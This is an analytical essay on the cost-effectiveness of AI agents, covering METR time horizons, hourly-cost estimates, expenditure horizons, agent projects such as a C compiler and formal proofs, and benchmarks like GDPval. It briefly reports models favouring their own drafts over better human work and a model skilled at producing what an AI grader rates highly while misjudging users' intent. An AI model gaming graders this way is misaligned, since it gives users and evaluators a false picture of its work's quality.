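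In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. METR had earlier estimated a doubling every 6.5 months for 2019 to 2025. The new tests also included work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the evaluations useful.

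If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a week, it fails at half of the week-long tasks it attempts. An attempt that uses a billion tokens in the mix above costs $1,950 at the model's November price, so each success would cost about $3,900, compared with $4,800 for a person. GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper, and the token count could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even so, the cost of using agents is much closer to the cost of human labour on the longest tasks they can finish than on hour-long ones.

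### Ord's hourly costs

A time horizon doesn't show how much an agent costs to run, because METR lets agents spend until their success rate stops rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of one attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours therefore costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

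Ord read the costs off a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart plots the time horizon each model reached against the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line for the lowest hourly cost that still touched the model's curve, and called the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Just before the sweet spot, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and just after it, by less.

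He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If returns stayed at that level, doubling the horizon would cost about a thousand times as much. Ord acknowledges that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but he needed one because METR had run some models much further into the plateau than others. These are some of his readings:

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
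|---|---|---|
| Person | Any length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks (its full horizon) | $350 |

The cost of a whole task rises even faster than these hourly figures. GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task would cost $525. If half of attempts succeed and checking the results is free, each success would cost $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for a person.

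Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots, where the correlation was weak, and at their saturation points. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they continued to rise, METR's trend would overstate what agents could do economically, and practical use would fall further behind it.

Ord himself noted problems with the data. Judging by its page, METR appears to have estimated its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older model, o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. If o3's true cost were a quarter of the estimate, its $350 an hour would fall to about $88. That is less than the person's rate, but half of the attempts fail, so each success would still cost more than hiring a person. Ord also had few models to compare, and some curves jumped at the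 end because models had not submitted their answers until the budget was nearly gone. A later METR chart, which measured spending in tokens instead of dollars, showed the same link between horizon and spending but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

METR has since raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which would cut the hourly cost at that horizon by about a third if spending per task stayed the same. But METR times people who are new to a project, and it thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who know the work. An experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task in less time, which would lower the labor cost that agents have to beat.

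### Larger tasks or higher spending?

Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that total spending can rise because agents do larger tasks or because they cost more relative to a person doing the same task. If an agent costs $10 on a one-hour task and its successor costs $80 on an eight-hour task, spending has grown eightfold, but both agents cost a twelfth of what a person would charge at $120 an hour. Further progress of this kind would not make agents more expensive than people. If the successor instead had to spend $80 to finish a one-hour task that the older agent could not do, it would cost two-thirds of the person's $120, and its cost could rise by only half before the two were equal.

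Greenblatt expects each model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first and then level off, with better models extending the proportional range. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from such extensions. Exceptions include the systems that reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably spent much more relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, he expects a long stretch of weaker but useful returns, in which eight times the spending might double the horizon. Each doubling would then quadruple the agent's cost relative to a person's.

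The charts in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of growth occurred. A commenter proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. AISI's power of 0.7 to 1.0 supports Greenblatt, because it suggests that longer tasks don't need more tokens per hour of human work. However, it describes the cheapest successes of many models, whereas Ord asked what each model costs near its limit.

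AISI's hacking results are more relevant to that question. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had horizons of about 2 hours, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. With 50 million tokens, their horizons were about 14 hours, or about 3.6 million tokens per hour. An earlier model needed 3.75 million tokens per hour at the smaller budget and 12.5 million at the larger one. Each model therefore became more expensive per hour as its horizon grew, as Ord described, but the newer models needed only about a third as many tokens per hour at either budget. At 99 cents per million tokens, even 12.5 million tokens per hour cost about $12, so in this field, at least, rising hourly costs have not brought agents near human wages.

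### How long does a high price last?

Denain of Epoch AI objected that Ord had compared only models that were the best available when they came out. A task may be expensive when an agent first completes it but cheap soon afterwards. Denain imagines that reproducing the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, the lower end of Denain's estimate, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

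By Ord's figures, a success at o3's full horizon cost nearly six times as much as a person. With costs falling by a factor of five to ten each year, an agent would match the person's price after a delay of about 9 to 13 months. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months in the meantime, the best models would by then finish tasks 6 to 12 times as long. The tasks that agents could do at a competitive price would therefore be much shorter than METR's headline figure, but their length would grow at the same rate.

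Ord predicts that the gap will keep widening, which would require each new record to cost more relative to human labour than the last. He and Greenblatt disagree about whether this will happen, and falling prices do not settle the question. Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first users may pay a lot. His estimate of how fast prices fall comes mostly from benchmark questions, so nobody knows whether the cost of week-long tasks will fall as fast.

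### METR's expenditure horizon

Agents that do research also have to run experiments, which can cost more than the model. METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, includes both costs. It is the budget at which an agent and a person improve a result by the same amount. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. If *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) are the scores that an agent and a person reach after spending *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* at which *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≥ *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*). In a companion review of such measures, METR notes that the horizon has no finite value if agents outperform people at every budget.

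METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind every record. From this, it estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of labour, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

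METR then ran agents based on six models, starting from record 78. Every agent had four machines with eight H100s each and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. None of the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

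These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, which would make its estimates of the agents' horizons too short. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and none of that time counted towards any particular record. Earlier agents had also contributed to record 78, leaving fewer easy improvements to find. But some of the agents' gains would be useless in practice. The maintainer of the speedrun would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

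Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, so cutting token prices tenfold would have reduced the total by only 9% to 27%. Human contributors needed far less computing. The two that METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of their own records. One said that the bottleneck was ideas. METR expects that a better program around the model would waste fewer experiments, but doubts that this would lengthen the expenditure horizon much or raise the largest speed-up the agents could find.

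### Why agents win at small budgets and lose at large ones

Even if $1,000 spent on an agent initially buys more improvement than $1,000 spent on a person, an owner who keeps paying for the agent can stop getting improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach the whole tree. Once the low apples are gone, running the robot again achieves nothing, however cheap it is.

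Let λ (lambda) be the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>H</sub> the money spent on the agent and the person, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> the rates at which each finds apples. The share of apples left is

λe^(−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ)e^(−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub>)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can reach. Suppose that the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as the person, with rates of 1 and 0.1 per $1,000. Working alone, each would pick these shares:

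| Money spent | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25.3% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 34.6% | 18.1% |
| $5,000 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 40.0% | 63.2% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $5,100. Raising spending from $5,000 to $10,000 increases the share of apples picked by 0.3 percentage points for the agent and 24 for the person. The best plan for a $10,000 budget is to spend the first $1,800 on the agent and the rest on the person, who together pick 71% of the apples.

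Making the agent ten times cheaper would lengthen its expenditure horizon by less than 1%, because it could still reach only 40% of the apples. A better agent that could reach 60% would lengthen the horizon to about $9,200 at the original price. Lower prices would still help an owner who used both the agent and a person. For $10,000, they could pick 77% of the apples with the cheaper agent and 79% with the better one. In this model, cheaper calls are therefore clearly useful as a complement to human work, but they do little to help the agent replace people on problems where it lacks reach.

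The speedrun partly supports the idea that agents have a limited reach. Muon, a new training method that a human contributor developed there, cut training time by 21%, and other developers have since adopted it widely. Two changes from AI systems sped up existing operations, cutting training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to bring a quick round of improvements before progress slows again. They don't account for human discoveries that might create new easy improvements for agents to find, or for people using AI to work faster.

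Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a similar pattern on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, where a program scores every attempt. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session and rated the best solution at each point on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to express the chance that one player beats another. They compared the agents with a baseline that makes independent attempts and keeps the best result. The best of *n* such attempts beats the best of *m* others with probability n/(n + m), so ten times as many attempts always add 400 Elo points. Several agents improved faster than this at first, but all four were improving more slowly by the time they reached the largest budgets.

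People showed the opposite pattern in programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days. Their ratings rose faster with each doubling of the time spent, and on one contest problem the ten best contestants eventually overtook agents that had led early on. However, that comparison uses days rather than dollars. With the mix above, 100 million tokens on Fable 5.2 would cost only about $99, less than an hour of an engineer's time costs. The contestants were also exceptional, and selecting those who finished near the top favours people who were still improving late in the contest.

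Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent slows down because it commits early to one approach and then only refines it. If so, starting again can recover some of the lost progress. On a shape-packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points, or about an 82% win rate. In the apple-picking model, new sessions with the same agent would have the same limit. Both explanations could be right, because Elo ratings are based on which solution is better, not by how much, so restarts could keep winning by smaller and smaller margins.

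## What have agents completed, in easily checked projects and in ordinary paid work?

Agents have finished software and mathematics projects that would take people weeks or years, some for a few hundred dollars. In each of the best-documented cases, a program could check the work along the way. Agents do less well at ordinary paid work, which usually needs a person to judge the result, but they are improving quickly. On one set of freelance projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

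### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a working program to improve and a second program that scores each new version. The system puts some of the best versions so far, with their scores, into a prompt. A Gemini model proposes changes, the scoring program runs the new version, and the system stores that version for later prompts. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast, to produce many suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones.

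On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs.

The paper doesn't report a cost in dollars, but it compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, a similar system from 2023. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. Better models let AlphaEvolve use only thousands of samples, and it did worse when the researchers limited it to a small model.

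A later study of the system, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), found that the most economical way to beat the published record on one of the easier problems was to run the cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so price mattered only once a model was good enough for the problem. Every result also depended on having a scoring program, a requirement that Novikov and colleagues call the system's main limitation.

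### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, with the goal of using it to build Linux. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000.

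The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it still relies on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. In a review that Willison quotes, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, likened the work to a competent textbook implementation.

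Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code and spent most of his effort on the tests around it. When there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder because it was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC and a random selection compiled with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This divided the work on the kernel into many small tasks that the agents could check separately.

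Cheaper calls do not explain why the project succeeded in 2026. At GPT-4's original prices, the same tokens would have cost $68,400, or about 14 weeks of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. That would still have been a low price for such a compiler, but GPT-4 could not have built one. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models in the series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Anthropic charged the same token prices for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the difference came from the model, or perhaps from better tests.

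Even with good tests, progress eventually stalled. Carlini tried hard to close the remaining gaps, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking parts that already worked.

### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and see some example tests. It passes only if its version produces exactly the same output on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent cannot pass by storing the expected answers.

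Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $9,600 to $81,600 at $120 an hour. The best rebuilt versions failed one test out of 2,001, so they did not meet the benchmark's definition of success.

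Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run after about 4% of its spending. The project would still have made economic sense if model calls had cost ten times as much, because the agent would have cost about a quarter of the lowest estimate for a person.

Model quality also had a large effect. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only by rebuilding simpler programs such as a calendar tool. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt for its public ranking. Using all of them would cost $9,900 on Claude Fable 5.2,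 assuming the same mix of tokens as earlier for long runs.

Few real projects come with such an exact specification, because a client who wants new software has no finished copy whose output the developer could match. The original programs are also open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results. In a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a writer who appears to work at METR says that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than the team had hoped.

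### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification on every allowed input, while ordinary tests check only some inputs. A proof checker confirms each step, but experts have needed years to write such proofs by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem.

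Before a program can be proved correct, someone has to state exactly what it should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, gives this as one reason software is harder to verify than mathematics. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work by starting from fuzz tests that programmers had already written for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These tests feed a library large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. The researchers converted each test into a claim that the program would not crash on any input, which Claude then had to prove.

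The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The proofs do not cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) or faulty hardware.

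OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proofs but gives no cost. If Claude had written every line itself, at ten tokens a line, the output alone would have cost $72,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, or about $590 per library. The actual cost could be much lower or higher, because ordinary programs may have generated many of the lines and failed attempts would have added to the total.

Inc. Russia reports that, in a smaller project, an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. The same job had earlier taken three specialists five months. If each specialist worked 160 hours a month at $120 an hour, their time would cost $288,000, so the tool would still be cheaper if the price of model calls rose a hundredfold.

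A little human help can let models finish easily checked projects. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated the 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal proof into another proof language and proved the translations correct. They completed 97% without help. People then solved six very hard statements in about two working days, and the models then completed the rest. Theorem estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken people 2.75 years of work.

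Agents can fail even when a computer can check their work perfectly. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes an 11-day run in which an internal Anthropic model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines that a computer can check. People gave only occasional high-level guidance. Several earlier attempts had failed, even though the checker could have confirmed a correct proof. Anthropic credits the success to a tool that helps agents choose the most useful next step, which also lowered the cost of the run.

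Proofs are also only as useful as their specifications. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's software-testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults through its own tests. Two founders of the verification company Proofcraft warn that letting AI write the specifications as well could give developers a false sense of security.

### The price of fixing ordinary bugs

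These projects are unusual in scale, and a buyer may care more about routine repairs. VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in its own survey software, which has about 8,400 lines, and gave four models three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* gives the results:

| Model | Attempts passed, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
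| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

Each successful fix cost 36 times as much with Fable as with DeepSeek, but three of DeepSeek's four successes were on the easiest bug, which every model fixed every time. On the other four bugs, Fable succeeded in seven of 12 attempts, Opus in six, Kimi in two and DeepSeek in one. No model fixed the hardest bug, in which two faults hid each other.

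Someone with a good test suite could reasonably try DeepSeek first and pay for Opus or Fable only when DeepSeek fails. Raising Opus's limit from 70 to 100 tool calls per attempt increased its total from nine passes to ten, for about $33, but one extra pass could easily be luck.

According to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and its smallest model for simple bulk work. The post recommends Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, complex or long.

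### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much real freelance work agents can do. It contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $633. The index excludes projects that required talking with the client or working in a team.

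An agent gets the same brief and files that a freelancer had, and must produce the finished work. People compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Common failings included incomplete work, unusable files and poor quality.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are success rates and do not include what the attempts cost, but we can work out what an attempt is worth. Suppose a client would otherwise pay a freelancer $200, can judge the result at no cost, and hires the freelancer if the agent fails. One attempt then pays for itself if it costs less than $200 multiplied by the chance of success:

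| Success rate | Most that one attempt is worth |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 |
| 21% | $42 |
| 41.3% | $83 |

For $83, a client could buy more than 80 million tokens on Fable 5.2, with the mix assumed earlier, so the price of calls is unlikely to be the main obstacle on a typical project. The table somewhat favors agents, because they may succeed mostly on small projects that cost less than $200.

Token prices do not explain the ranking of the three models. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, and GPT-6 Astra costs 25% more, yet both scored about 21%. If Opus and Fable used the same number of tokens, a client could run Opus twice for the price of one Fable attempt. Two independent Opus attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time, still below Fable's 41.3%. The real figure would probably be lower, since repeated attempts tend to fail on the same tasks.

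The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is harder to interpret because developers improved both the models and the programs around them between the two dates, and agents may also have spent more per project. We cannot say how much each change contributed without running an older model on a larger budget. The controlled budget experiments described earlier separate these effects, but they did not include freelance work.

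### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task produces a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and tasks take an expert nearly seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The model succeeds if they judge its work to be better or equally good.

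GPT-5 succeeded about 39% of the time on GDPval. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers GDPval v2, a newer internal version with longer tasks, but reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what the original tasks would cost in practice. Let *M* be the cost of the model's attempt, *R* the cost of having an expert review it, *H* the cost of having the expert do the task alone, and *w* the model's chance of success. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever it is not good enough, the expected cost is

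M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, the expert's work cost $361 and a review cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, nearly 500 times less than the expert, but the whole process cost only 15% less. The table extends the calculation to some other cases:

| Case | Success rate | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | – | $361 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | $307 |
| GPT-5 with free calls | 39% | $306 |
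| Better model at GPT-5's cost | 83% | $148 |
| Better model at $20 per attempt | 83% | $167 |
| Better model at GPT-5's cost, free review | 83% | $62 |

Making GPT-5 free would save less than a dollar per task, while raising its success rate to 83% would save $159. Even a free model would have to succeed at least 24% of the time to be worth using, because the expert must also review its failures. An expensive model can easily be the better purchase for this work if it fails less often. Users of the better model could then save the most by reducing the cost of review.

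The calculation may overstate the cost of failure, since an expert might be able to repair a poor draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the harm from errors the reviewer misses. The tasks are more clearly defined than most office work, because the model receives a full description of what to produce, while an employee often has to find out what the manager wants.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

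Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research and operations. Graders compared the results by hand with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but no model met the standard on any task. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

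In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias would judge its own drafts poorly, so paying for ten drafts instead of one would not help much.

The averages of 65% and 82% include credit for partly successful work. No work in the test met the full standard, so the results can't be used to calculate a finite cost per success, although a larger set of tasks might have included occasional successes. A partly successful draft can still save an employee time, but how much depends on how long the employee spends finding and correcting its faults.

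These results seem to conflict with GDPval, where an older model matched or beat professionals 83% of the time, but the two tests set different standards. GDPval's graders compare two pieces of work on a fully described task, while Epoch AI's graders knew what the organisation needed, including things a brief might not mention.

### What do the scores show about price?

The large software projects and paid office work differ most clearly in the cost of checking. Cheap model calls are worth most when that cost does not rise with the number of attempts. Carlini's tests took a lot of effort to build, but the agents could then use them in nearly 2,000 sessions at little extra cost. If an expert had reviewed every session for $86, the average on GDPval, the reviews would have cost about $172,000, more than eight times the model bill.

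Most published costs for professional work come from model developers. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI compared Astra at its "xhigh" setting with Fable at maximum effort, and that Fable's score excluded nine of the 122 tasks. OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as often on a set of legal assignments at a sixth of the cost, so each pass cost less than a twelfth as much.

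On Epoch AI's own work the ranking was reversed, with Fable 17 points ahead, and the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a cost advantage on one test holds for other work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi suggests that the results may differ because Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. If so, its cost per success would look best where the instructions are complete and a program does the grading.

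The choice of tasks also affects how important price seems. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by economic size or a list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, biology and finance, where they expect the best models to be most valuable. They argue that many other tasks are already not worth Fable 5.2's price. Cheaper calls could make those tasks worth giving to an agent, if a cheap model does them well enough.

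### Is code a general tool?

Someone who expects cheap loops to become broadly useful could reply that software is not a narrow field. An agent that writes code can build a spreadsheet, draw a chart, edit audio, control a web browser or search thousands of documents, and it can write tests for its own work. Progress in programming would then spread to any job that people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this view, since most of its projects are not software development.

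Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, found a new way to predict the structure of the protein shells that carry gene therapies. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 shells it attempted. Fable 5.2 also controls robots better than earlier models, including on tasks Anthropic never trained it to do.

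If programming skill transferred fully, models with similar coding scores should do about equally well elsewhere. They don't. The article gives scores in three areas, to which we can add the Remote Labor Index:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
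| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | about 21% | – |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are less than five points apart in software, but Fable scores about twice as high on freelance projects and robot control. Gemini 4 Carbon scores lowest of the three in software but highest on business workflows. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra also ranks first overall despite weak results in software engineering. Performance outside software evidently depends on other skills too, such as interpreting images or understanding a brief.

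Code is more useful for checking some parts of an agent's work than others. An agent preparing a financial report can write a program to confirm that the totals add up and that every figure matches its source. A program that decides whether the report has picked out the findings the client needs is much harder to write, and the models in Epoch AI's test struggled with that kind of judgment.

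## What would still limit agents if calls were nearly free?

Usage data doesn't clearly show that businesses use agents mostly for cheap tasks or do far more with them whenever prices fall, as we would expect if price were the main obstacle. One likely reason is that inference is often a small part of the cost of a finished task, while the time people spend checking and correcting the work is a much larger part.

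### What businesses automate

For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic classified a million records of business use from August 2025. The businesses had connected their own software to Claude through its API and paid by the token. Each record was one prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the records, and office and administrative tasks about 10%. Education tasks made up 3.6%, compared with 12.3% on Anthropic's chat site. The most common fifth of task categories accounted for almost 90% of business use. In 77% of the records the customer delegated work to Claude, and in 12% someone worked on it together with Claude. On the chat site, the split between delegation and collaboration was nearly even.

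Anthropic repeated the exercise with data from November 2025 and found that business use had become more concentrated. By then, the ten most common tasks made up almost a third of API traffic, according to iAfrica.

Anthropic (2026) studied work done in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. They also had about 1.5 times as many turns, so people put more of their own time into them. There were large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

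### How much does use respond to price?

In the 2025 API data, groups of occupations whose tasks cost 1% more to run had 3% more use, probably because programming is both expensive to run and valuable. But when Anthropic compared otherwise similar tasks, each 1% of extra cost went with 0.29% less use.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as the small model Qwen 2 7B but processed about 9,000 times as many tokens.

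Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also used OpenRouter data, but they looked at open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. A 1% lower price was associated with 0.55% more use when they ignored differences between models, and 1.11% more when they compared hosts of the same model.

| Study | What it compared | Extra use when the price is 1% lower | Use after a tenfold price cut, at the same rate |
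|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and Midha | Different models | 0.05% to 0.07% | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Anthropic | Similar tasks with different costs | 0.29% | 2 times |
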